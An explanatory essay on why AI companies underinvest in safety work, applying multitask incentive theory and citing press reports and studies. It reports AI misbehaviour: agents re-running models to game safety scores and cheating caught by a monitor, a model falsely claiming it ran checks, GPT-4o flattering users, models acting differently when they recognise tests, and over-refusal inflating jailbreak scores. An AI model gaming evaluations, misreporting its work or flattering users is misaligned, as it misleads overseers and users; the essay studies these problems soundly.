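# Incentives for capability and safety work in AI research teams

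## What is the incentive problem between capability and safety work?

Companies that build large AI models hire researchers to do two kinds of work. Capability work aims to make a model more able or more useful, for example by raising its scores on tests of reasoning or coding. Safety work aims to find, understand or reduce the harm the model could do, through research, testing, monitoring and raising objections. Capability work usually shows results in scores within days or weeks, and later in revenue, while safety work often shows results late or never. A company that rewards the results it can see may therefore end up with less safety work than it wants, even if everyone there takes the risks seriously. Economists call this the multitask problem. When an employer rewards a task that is easy to measure, workers take effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium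 under Finite Evaluation* (2026), a paper on why AI systems game their tests, credits the founding result to Holmström and Milgrom (1991).

Suppose a team is about to release a new model, and one of its researchers has a week to spend on one of two tasks. She could change the training data, which would probably raise the model's coding score by Friday, and the whole team would see the result. Or she could investigate why the model twice reported running a set of checks when it had run none. That would take the week, and the cause may be a fault in her test set-up. She would most likely end up with a short note saying that nothing is wrong. In the unlikely case that she found a real problem, the release would be delayed, and her colleagues might not appreciate it.

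OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced a similar choice in April 2025, though there the leaders had to make it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to its model GPT-4o. The automated tests of the new version generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update, which turned out to flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them into impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days later and has since said that launching it was the wrong decision. Some of its staff were already studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but OpenAI had not yet made that research part of the release process, and no release test measured flattery.

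### Where one kind of work ends and the other begins

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) presents an economic model of how an AI company divides its computing power. It treats capability research as training stronger models and testing better methods, and safety research as making those models less likely to cause harm. Its reference case assumes that 50 percent of computing power goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. These shares also assume that each project can be classified as capability or safety research, which is hard for many projects.

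Training a model to follow instructions is the standard example of work that serves both capability and safety. A model that does what people ask is more useful and also safer, since it is more likely to obey an instruction to leave certain files alone. In OpenAI's account of its own training, the model writes answers, the company rates them, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The ratings cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the company's written rules for model behaviour, so no part of the training can be singled out as safety work. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering what goes on inside a model, includes a checklist of side effects that lists "executing clear instructions" and helpfulness under general capabilities.

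Work on human feedback can also advance both safety and capability. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) studies how a model can learn from the judgements of people with specialised knowledge. Its stated hope is to help with tasks that are hard to specify, including alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals people intend. It also acknowledges that better models of human judgement may bring further capability gains in the most advanced systems. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the point to two activities that most people would consider safety work. It argues that research into how neural networks work internally could suggest ways to make them more efficient, and that developers can use a test for dangerous abilities as a training target.

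*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such side effects capabilities externalities, and recommends that safety researchers report them alongside their safety results. Capability work can also affect safety. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), general capability gains can make a model more truthful but also more dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to build a weapon. The same paper criticizes the tendency to label research as safety-relevant because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. So a company cannot measure how much safety work it is getting by counting its safety team's members or papers.

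Because some safety work also improves capabilities, a researcher rewarded for capability results can work on safety all year and still favor the safety projects that also raise capability scores. Projects that only make a model safer are the most likely to be neglected.

Many safety tasks leave little trace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that much safety research consists of evaluating risks, which includes auditing models for objectives they should not have. When an audit finds nothing, the report looks much the same whether the search was thorough or lazy. A researcher who argues against a release also produces no artefact, and her colleagues may remember mainly the argument. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* counts loud objection by staff among the activities that hold these companies to account, so objecting is work in its own right, though job descriptions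 rarely include it. Preventing a problem also leaves little evidence that the work was needed. If OpenAI had held back its April 2025 update, there would have been no user complaints or public post-mortem, and the testers who had doubts could not have shown that they were right.

### What counts as an incentive

An incentive is anything a researcher values that depends on her work. The more her reward changes with her measured results, the stronger the incentive. Money is the obvious example, but some forms of pay are stronger incentives than others. A fixed salary hardly changes with this month's results, while a bonus may change a lot. Equity, a share in the ownership of the company, can be worth more than either. In principle it rewards both capability and safety work, since a good model would raise the share price and a disaster would lower it. But in a company of thousands, one researcher's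 work in a given week barely affects the price. Promotion depends more on her own work. Whoever decides on it has to compare people's records, and a gain on a coding test can be stated in one line.

Access to computing power (compute) is an incentive that outsiders easily overlook. A researcher without chips cannot run experiments, so she has little to show at her next review. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kim that every team at the company has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they have, and that allocating it causes the company's most intense internal conversations. He has also described allocating chips as "pain and suffering", according to a Fortune (2026) report on a chip shortage. The shortage affects even the research teams at Nvidia, which designs the chips.

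In 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people, and pledged it a fifth of the compute the company had secured so far, spread over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got this, and instead received far less from a regular budget that the company reassessed every quarter. The New Yorker later put the actual share at 1 to 2 percent, according to Tech Brew. These are press reports, and Fortune's relies on unnamed sources, but both say the team received much less than it was pledged. A researcher choosing between teams would have had good reason to give the quarterly budget more weight than the pledge.

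Authorship and publication matter to researchers because they can show a published paper to future employers, but not an internal memo. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work). He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. If he was right, safety researchers there lost some of the non-financial reward for their work.

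Leaders also reward people by listening to them, and can punish them by no longer listening or, most harshly, by dismissing them. In October 2026, three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, warned that their treatment could discourage others from speaking up (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Korbak believes he lost his job for raising concerns about the company's shrinking ability to monitor the reasoning of its AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI denies any connection with safety concerns and cites a "significant breach of trust". The public record does not settle which account is true, but the effect on the remaining employees' incentives depends on which one they believe.

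### Leaders who cannot see safety work, and leaders who do not want enough of it

A company may do too little safety work because its leaders want it but cannot tell whether anyone is doing it well, or because they do not want more than they are getting. One way to distinguish these causes is to imagine that the head of research could read a complete and truthful record of what each researcher did last week and how valuable each hour was. If she would then praise a careful audit and promote the person who did it, the problem was that she could not see how valuable the work was. If she would still ask for the coding score, better records would not help, because she does not want more safety work.

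Real cases are seldom easy to classify. If a safety team gets only a small part of its promised compute, the company's leaders might have been unable to judge its work, or they might have come to want other things more. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026, describes something closer to a lack of will. Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds* reproduces passages in which he writes that the company sprints from launch to launch without the care he thinks necessary, and that its approach to safety begins with optimism about solving problems as they arise. Leaders with that outlook would ask for too little safety work even if they had no competitors. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

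Competition makes the incentive problem worse, at least in theory. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Work on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while work on safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe but delays AGI. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Past a certain number, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI's arrival to leave it worse off.

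An example with invented numbers, much simpler than the paper's set-up, shows how that last result can arise. AGI is worth 100 to the firm that wins, but there is a 20 percent chance that it instead ends in a catastrophe in which every firm loses 50. With two equal firms, each can expect 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40 from the prize, less 0.2 × 50 = 10 for the catastrophe, a gain of 30. With ten firms, each can expect only 8 from the prize and still loses 10 from the catastrophe, for a net loss of 2. Yet a firm that drops out while the other nine carry on expects to lose 10, so it is better off racing. Wioletta Dziuda argues similarly in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm may as well try to win, because the catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part.

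Other models are less bleak. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that, with two firms, a low risk of disaster keeps the race going and a high risk rules it out. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) looks at businesses that buy access to an AI model. Accidents cost these businesses money, so they will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. However, the market may reward only some kinds of safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) expects fierce competition to produce considerable investment against many types of accident, but argues that companies still neglect research on rare catastrophes.

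None of these models shows how much competition shifts an actual company's budget. If competition does shift the budget, better job design would not fix that. Even a bonus scheme that tracked safety work perfectly would deliver only the amount the leaders had chosen, which would still be too small. The remedies that Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors consider lie mostly outside the firm: fewer competitors, rules on resources, a cautious public project, or commitments to go slowly that rivals can believe. Job design determines how much safety work a company gets from the effort it means to devote to it. If a company sets aside 5 percent of its compute for safety research but its researchers drift towards safety projects that also raise scores, it gets less of the safety work it meant to support.

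### Separation and combination

Leaders who want safety work but cannot easily see it can arrange the jobs in two basic ways. One is separation, in which the company gives capability work and safety work to different people. For example, one researcher works on the model's coding score, while another, whose pay and prospects do not depend on that score, works on the model's false reports about its checks. OpenAI's Superalignment team followed this pattern until it dissolved in May 2024. Gizmodo describes the Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in February 2026, as its apparent successor.

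When the two roles are combined, the same people do both capability and safety work. The researcher with the coding idea is also responsible for dealing with the odd behaviour, and the company has to set her pay, targets and deadlines so that she neglects neither. The hands-on testing before OpenAI's April 2025 launch somewhat resembled this arrangement, since experienced model designers tried out the new version and reported how it felt. The same review also included separate safety evaluations that could block a release, so one company can use both arrangements at once for different parts of the work.

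## Why is safety work harder to measure?

However a company divides the jobs, it has to judge whether the safety work is good. It will usually rely on a measure, such as a test score or a count of problems found, which can mislead it through noise or distortion. Noise is random error, unrelated to what the researcher did. A measure is distorted when it doesn't move with what the company values, so a researcher can raise it without creating that value. Feltham and Xie (1994) call a distorted measure incongruent.

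Suppose the model described earlier, which reported running checks when it had run none, does this in 10 percent of short coding tasks and 30 percent of long ones, and that customers mostly give it long ones. A researcher tests it on 100 short tasks. Chance alone will typically put her result about 3 percentage points above or below 10 percent. With 10,000 short tasks, this noise shrinks to 0.3 points, but her estimate is still close to 10 percent when the figure the company needs is 30. More short tasks will never close that gap, because none of them show how the model behaves on long tasks. If she then trains the model on short tasks until it stops making false reports on them, her score will improve, but customers may notice no difference.

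Georgiadis (2022), in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, sets out the general model. If a worker puts effort a₁ into one activity and a₂ into another, the measured result is

x = m₁a₁ + m₂a₂ + ε

and the value to the employer is ω₁a₁ + ω₂a₂. The term ε is the noise. Averaging n independent readings divides its variance by n but leaves m₁ and m₂ as they were, and unless these stand in the same proportion as ω₁ and ω₂, the measure is distorted. Georgiadis gives the example of Volkswagen, which in 2008 planned a drastic increase in its American sales and promised executives and engineers lucrative rewards for meeting targets. Better cars would have raised sales and helped the company. Masking the emissions of its diesel engines also raised sales, but harmed the company (m₂ was positive and ω₂ negative). Counting the sales more accurately would not have separated the two.

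In this theory, noise matters because people dislike pay that depends on luck. A worker who didn't mind the risk would accept strong incentives based on a noisy measure, and those incentives would still lead her to do the right work. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that a distorted measure generally misdirects even this worker.

Both faults appeared in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study published that August by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The study had AI agents invent training methods to make small language models less likely to deceive, flatter or leak private data, and scored each method on public tests. In 26 of 1,601 attempts, an agent re-ran the same model to try for a better score. One agent described this in its written reasoning as "a lottery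 on a fixed-quality model". This was an attempt to exploit noise in the scores, and averaging several scores for each method would largely defeat it.

Averaging would not have helped in a side experiment where the agents worked towards a single test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the text it is reading. The best method closed 71 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2 percent of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12 percent on the other. A similar experiment used tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards. A model that refuses nearly everything is hard to jailbreak but of little use. On one of the tests, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 95 percent of the gap, while methods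 that did not closed 43 percent.

### Rare harms, quiet quarters and bad news

Many of the harms that safety work aims to prevent are rare. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one of every 100,000 conversations, and a researcher halves that rate. A test of 10,000 conversations would show no failures about 90 percent of the time before her work and 95 percent of the time after it, so it could hardly detect the improvement. More data would reduce the noise, but the company would need about 300,000 conversations without a single failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. Longer tasks are even more expensive to test. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when AI agents work for days, and that observing them reliably can take many long runs. They worry that work on such failures will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback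 is easier to get.

Some harms also appear late. A safeguard may fail a year after release, when the researcher who built it has changed teams and others have retrained the model several times. The company then has evidence of the failure but can no longer easily connect it to her work. Even the August 2026 study, which tested its methods in several ways, did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

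A period without a serious incident is weak evidence that prevention is working, since a careless team may have been lucky. Suppose a careful team has a 2 percent chance of a serious incident each quarter, a careless team has a 6 percent chance, and a head of research thinks a team is equally likely to be either. After one quarter without an incident, she should raise her estimate that the team is careful from 50 percent to 51 percent. After five years without one, her estimate should be about 70 percent, but many of the people she was judging may have left by then.

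A language model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. For instance, it might notice that a scenario is artificial and act more cautiously than it would with a real user. Adding test questions does not remove this bias if the model can recognise those too. A training method could even raise a safety score by making the model better at spotting tests, without changing how it treats users. In their trials on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated.

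Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes a developer who has to decide whether it can widely release a model that is capable of extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in the laboratory. According to the document, current measures of how well frontier models are aligned focus on relatively surface-level properties. It also distinguishes oversight that is merely noisy, for example because experts disagree on hard problems, from oversight with systematic errors that a clever model can learn to exploit, as a student might learn which wrong answers a less intelligent teacher will mark as correct.

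Finally, good safety work may produce bad news. If a team reports fifteen problems this quarter and five last quarter, its manager cannot tell from the count whether the team searched harder or the model got worse. A team whose manager dislikes bad news can also report fewer problems by looking less closely. In the August 2026 study, for example, a monitoring system searched the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 (2.4 percent). If Chen and colleagues had skipped that search, they would have had no cheating to report, and a casual reader might have thought better of the study.

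### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A benchmark, a standard test that yields a score, gives a result at once, but the result may reveal little about safety in particular. For *Safetywashing* (2024), researchers from the Center for AI Safety and several universities examined how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability. They scored 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. To give each model a single capability score, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of results that varies most between models. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the models' test results.

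Next they ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 100 percent when two rankings agree exactly, around zero when they are unrelated, and −100 percent when one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5 percent between the mathematics parts of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests. They treated correlations below 40 percent as low. In the selection below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

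| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising models stronger than their overseers) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Does not repeat common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
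| GCG | Resists jailbreaks that add a computer-generated string to a request | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study tracked capability closely. On the benchmarks in the last few rows, more capable models tended to do worse, so researchers could not expect to raise those scores by using a larger model. A benchmark's label was a poor guide to whether it tracked capability. ANLI, an older test built from questions that had fooled earlier models, counts as a test of resistance to attack, as the jailbreak tests do, yet its correlation with capability was 81.5 percent. A low correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than general capability,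 and the paper acknowledges that this does not make the benchmark good.

The paper traces the distortion in one measure, the Brier score, to how the score is calculated. Researchers use it to judge calibration, such as whether a model that claims to be 90 percent sure is right 90 percent of the time. A lower score is better. The score is the sum of two parts, one for the mismatch between confidence and accuracy and one that shrinks as a highly accurate model gets more accurate. A model that is always 90 percent sure and right 90 percent of the time has no mismatch, so it scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A model that is always completely sure but right only 92 percent of the time scores (1 − 0.92)² = 0.0064 for mismatch and 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736 for accuracy, for a total of 0.08. The overconfident model gets the better score because it is slightly more accurate. Across the language models in the study,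 the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure of only the mismatch had a correlation of 20.1 percent.

A bonus tied to TruthfulQA would therefore pay largely for capability. If a company rewarded its safety researchers when this year's model outscored last year's, they could collect the bonus because a colleague had trained a larger model. Rewarding improvements to one fixed model would be better, since a safety method can make a real difference to that model's score even on a benchmark that tracks capability across models. *Safetywashing* warns that such norms have historically been weak because later researchers easily ignore them.

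The figures come from older models such as Llama-3 70B, which are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, and correlations can change. The paper suggests that ANLI may have measured something distinct from general performance in earlier models, before the two became hard to tell apart. It recommends reassessing benchmarks as training techniques change, so a company that wants to use one in 2026 would have to recalculate the correlation on its own models.

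### Safety work that can be scored

Chen and colleagues held the model fixed, and their study is good evidence that a company can score some safety work. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and hallucination (making claims that a source does not support), each with three to five public benchmarks. A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, so raising a result from 60 to 80 percent scored 0.5. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, so an agent could not win by neglecting one benchmark. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together and then takes a root, so a method that scores 0.8 on two benchmarks and zero on a third gets zero overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.53.

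Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They could see which benchmarks counted but not the test questions. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They also tested each failure on one benchmark hidden from the agents, and used an auditing tool called Petri to run simulated conversations. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. In a separate project, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also reports an AI agent that lowers the rate of scored safety failures, including sycophancy and political bias.

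For comparison, 28 human safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, proposed methods for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while the ideas of six human researchers closed 20 percent on average. The comparison favored the agents, however, because the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Taking the best of so many noisy scores also makes the winning method look better than it is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A single unimproved benchmark is enough to reduce the whole score to zero, and a researcher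 who could run her method once would at least learn which benchmark it had failed to improve. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

The score also leaves out much of the safety work in the study. People had to choose the failures, find suitable benchmarks, and read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before including it. No benchmark measured how well they did this. The study did not cover failures that are new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for them, and those may include the ones a company most needs to find.

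A higher score also did not always mean a safer model. For two failures, Chen and colleagues used the Petri audit to test weak, middling and winning methods. The audit rates the worst behaviour in a conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is better. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7, so the winner showed no visible gain over the mid-ranked method. On prompt injection, the winner was only slightly better, at 2.1 compared with 2.5. The pattern is uncertain because so few methods were audited, and the small models may have had little room left to improve. But if it holds more widely, a prize for the top score would reward effort that makes the model no safer.

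The monitor that searched for cheating ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tended to reveal their intentions in their reasoning. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence, since the systems may share blind spots.

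They argue more broadly that machines will take over any task that people can reduce to a metric, while the human time needed to verify the results stays scarce. Costs in the August 2026 study fit this argument. An agent used about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. If this holds for safety work in general, AI agents will do more of the work that a company can score, leaving human researchers with work that is harder to measure than what they do now.

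### A difference of degree

Capability measures have the same faults. The checks meant to protect capability in the August 2026 study were noisy. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a model could lose around 11 points before a method failed. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, yet all ten passed. More questions would fix that, but capability scores can be distorted too. Anthropic notes in its recommendations that models quickly reach the top of even difficult benchmarks, which then stop showing progress, and that the practical effect of AI often lags behind impressive scores.

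A company can check a capability score against users' experience. If a model does well on a coding test but writes poor code, programmers will notice within days, and some will complain or switch to a competitor. But a misleading safety score may go uncorrected until harm occurs, and may remain uncorrected afterward if the harm is rare or hard to trace.

Companies can also count things other than benchmark scores, but each count brings its own mixture of noise and distortion.

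| Measure of safety work | Noise | Distortion | How a researcher or team can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Moderate: results vary between runs, especially on small tests | Often rises with general capability, with needless refusals or when the model recognises the test | Re-run until a lucky score appears; train on imitations of the test; use only one benchmark |
| Problems found | Moderate: chance affects which faults a search turns up | Rises when the model gets worse as well as when the search gets better; treats trivial and grave faults alike | Split one fault into several reports; collect easy, minor faults; search less if the manager prefers low numbers |
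| Incidents | Very high for serious harms, which are too few to separate skill from luck | Depends on how many people use the model and whether anyone reports the harm; misses harms that come later | Narrow the definition of an incident; discourage reports; blame the user |
| Papers | Moderate: acceptance depends partly on the choice of reviewers | Favours new, publishable results over routine checks and confidential findings | Present capability work as safety work; divide one result among several papers |
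| Reviews completed | Low: anyone can count them | Severe: a careful review and a hasty one both count as one | Choose simple cases; approve quickly; break one review into parts |

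## What happens to safety work when capability results are rewarded?

A company with poor measures of safety work still has to decide how strongly to reward capability work, which it can measure better. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models how that decision affects the tasks an employer cannot measure. One of its main examples is a dispute over some reformers' proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents replied that teachers would then drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, so a fixed wage would be better. The paper sets out conditions under which, in its model, the opponents are right.

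### One task

Suppose a researcher does only capability work. She puts in effort c, and each unit is worth 1 to the company. The effort costs her c²/2, so each additional hour of work is harder than the last. The company cannot see her effort, only a result x = c + ε, where ε is noise with variance σ². It pays her a salary plus a bonus of b for each unit of x. One more unit of effort earns her b and costs her c, so she stops at c = b.

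A higher bonus rate therefore gets more work out of her, but it also makes her pay depend more on luck. If r stands for her aversion to risk, the uncertainty is as bad for her as losing rb²σ²/2 in certain pay. The company ends up bearing that cost, because it has to offer a salary high enough to keep her. Taking the value of the work and subtracting her effort and her risk, the two of them together gain

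b − b²/2 − rb²σ²/2

which is largest when

b = 1/(1 + rσ²)

If there is no noise, or she doesn't mind risk, the company should pay her the full value of each unit (b = 1). If rσ² is 1, the best rate is 0.5, and she works half as hard as she would at b = 1. If rσ² is 3, the best rate is 0.25. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) derives a more general version, in which the company should also pay a higher rate to people whose effort responds more to pay.

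Under this formula, the best bonus rate reaches zero only if the noise or the aversion to risk is unlimited, yet many firms pay fixed wages even where they have good measures of output. Holmström and Milgrom's explanation was that most jobs contain more than one task.

### Adding a task that nobody measures

Suppose the researcher also puts effort s into safety work, for which the company has no usable measure. The numbers below are invented for illustration, but the reasoning is Holmström and Milgrom's. Her total cost of effort is now

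(c² + s²)/2 + γcs

where γ (gamma) describes how the two tasks interact. If γ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, so effort on one makes effort on the other more costly. This is the case when both have to fit into the same tiring week. If γ is negative, they are complements, and effort on one makes the other easier. The company pays her b per unit of capability effort and nothing for safety. She cares about safety herself, however, and each unit of s is worth m to her. Noise can be left out for now.

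She keeps working on each task until the last unit costs her as much as it brings:

c + γs = b

s + γc = m

Solving these two equations gives

c = (b − γm)/(1 − γ²)

s = (m − γb)/(1 − γ²)

as long as both are positive. If one of them would be negative, she does none of that task and works on the other alone, up to c = b or s = m. The table shows the results for m = 0.5 and γ = 0.5. Its last column gives the joint gain, assuming that a unit of safety work is also worth 1 to the company. It adds up the value of both kinds of work and the researcher's own satisfaction, then subtracts her cost of effort.

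| Bonus rate b | Capability effort c | Safety effort s | Total effort | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The researcher cares as much about safety in the bottom row as in the top one, since m is 0.5 throughout, but acting on that concern has become harder. The second equation can be rewritten as s = m − γc, so each unit of capability effort reduces safety effort by half a unit. Her total effort doubles, so a manager would see a busier researcher with better results and might well conclude that the bonus was working.

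With no noise, the one-task formula recommends b = 1, which gives the worst outcome in the table. Holmström and Milgrom's formula for a job with an unmeasured second task becomes, in this example,

b = (1 − γp)/(1 + rσ²(1 − γ²))

where p is the value to the company of a unit of safety work and σ² is again the noise in the capability measure. With p = 1 and no noise, the best rate is 0.5. With p = 1.2, it falls to 0.4. So a company that comes to value safety more should pay less for capability results, even if its capability measure is perfect.

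If p is greater than 1/γ, the formula gives a negative rate, so the company would do best to fine her for capability results. Holmström and Milgrom point out that a worker who can spoil her own measured results without any loss to herself would do so to avoid the fine, so the lowest practical rate is zero.

They also note that offering any incentive has a fixed cost. In the example, the researcher does no capability work if the bonus rate is below 0.25, because she would rather spend the effort on safety. If the capability measure is noisy, such a bonus makes her pay uncertain and gains the company nothing. With p = 1, the best rate falls gradually from 0.5 to about 0.38 as rσ² rises from zero to 0.44. Beyond that point, the company does best to pay no bonus and leave this researcher to safety work. A small change in circumstances can therefore justify scrapping a bonus scheme rather than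 trimming it.

### When the two kinds of work help each other

If the tasks are complements, a capability bonus increases safety work. With γ = −0.5 and m still at 0.5, a researcher with no bonus chooses c = 0.33 and s = 0.67. Raising b to 0.5 lifts both to 1. This might happen if she builds a tool that records everything the model does during a coding task, to find out why the coding score is stuck. The tool also lets her check quickly whether the model ran the checks it reported. With p = 1 and no noise, the company should now pay her 1.5 per unit, more than the capability work itself is worth, because the bonus also increases safety work.

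Holmström and Milgrom stress that this effect depends on the worker's own costs. It does not arise merely because one kind of work makes the other's output more valuable. Suppose customers will pay for a powerful model only if they trust it. Safety work then makes capability work more valuable to the company, but the researcher has no more hours in her week, and an audit still takes a day she could have spent on the coding score.

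### When only total time is costly

Much of Holmström and Milgrom's paper deals with the limiting case γ = 1. The cost of effort is then (c + s)²/2, which depends only on the total, so an hour of either task is equally tiring. The formulas for c and s no longer work, because they would divide by zero, but the researcher simply does whichever task brings her more per hour. With m = 0.5, a bonus rate of 0.49 leaves her doing only safety work and a rate of 0.51 only capability work. She will do both only if b equals m exactly, and then she doesn't mind how she divides her time and will follow the company's wishes.

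Economists describe this as equal pay at the margin, where "pay" includes whatever satisfaction she gets from the work. Real tasks are unlikely to be perfect substitutes, but a milder version of the problem remains when they are close. With γ = 0.9, for example, she does some of each task only if b is between 0.45 and about 0.56. A company that doesn't know how much she cares about safety would have trouble setting b within that range.

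Suppose the company now finds a noisy measure of safety work and pays a bonus for it. Suppose also that the researcher has no motivation of her own (m = 0) and that the company needs some of both tasks. The two bonus rates must then be equal, or she will drop the task that pays less. If the safety measure is so noisy that rσ² is 4, the best rate for both tasks is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Even if the company can measure capability perfectly, and would pay a rate of 1 for it if it were the only task, it should pay only 0.2 here. Both rates have to fall further as the safety measure gets noisier, and they fall to zero if there is no safety measure.

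Holmström describes two ways to encourage work that is hard to measure. An employer can pay for it directly, even if the measure is poor, or reduce the reward for whatever competes with it. His example is a salesperson who affects both the quantity sold, which the firm can count, and the firm's reputation, which it has to judge from customer feedback. That feedback is poor because unhappy customers write in more often than happy ones, and some important customers never have time to comment. This gives the firm a reason to pay a lower commission on sales.

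### Why a fixed salary can be best

Without a bonus, the researcher needs another reason to work. Many earlier models assumed that people dislike all work and do none unless their pay depends on it. Holmström and Milgrom instead assume that workers enjoy working up to some limit and need incentives only to go beyond it.

Suppose a researcher on a fixed salary is happy to work 40 hours a week and has no preference between capability and safety work. The company asks for 30 hours of capability work and 10 of safety work, and she has no reason to refuse. Then it adds a bonus, however small, for capability results. Only capability work now earns her extra money, so she moves all 40 hours to it and adds some overtime. If the model is worthless without any safety work, the company gains nothing from the bonus. Penalising capability results would not help either, because she would stop doing capability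 work and work fewer hours in total. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if she doesn't mind risk.

Holmström and Milgrom used this result to explain why few homeowners' remodelling contracts reward builders for finishing on time, even though builders often finish late and the delays can badly disrupt a household. Contracts for commercial buildings often include such rewards. Holmström and Milgrom say that commercial buyers can specify the quality they want and check it, whereas a homeowner who paid for speed would get less courtesy, care and helpful advice. They acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design and each change would void the deadline.

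They apply the same reasoning to people who divide their time between their own projects and team projects. If an employer rewards individual projects and cannot tell who contributed what to the team projects, people will neglect the team projects. Much of the safety work in a research group is team work of this kind, such as checking a colleague's test set-up or reading the records of someone else's model.

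The fixed-salary result depends on the company having no usable measure of the second task and on the first task being worth nothing without the second. It also depends on people willingly doing some of the second task unpaid, finding the two tasks equally tiring, and having no preference between them.

When Holmström and Milgrom compare employees with independent contractors, they no longer assume that the second task is essential. A fixed salary is still best for an employee if the company gains more when she divides the hours she works willingly between both tasks in a sensible way than when she puts full effort into only one. In an AI company, that depends on how much harm results if a particular researcher does no safety work. If the harm is small, perhaps because colleagues elsewhere are doing that work, a strong capability bonus may be better.

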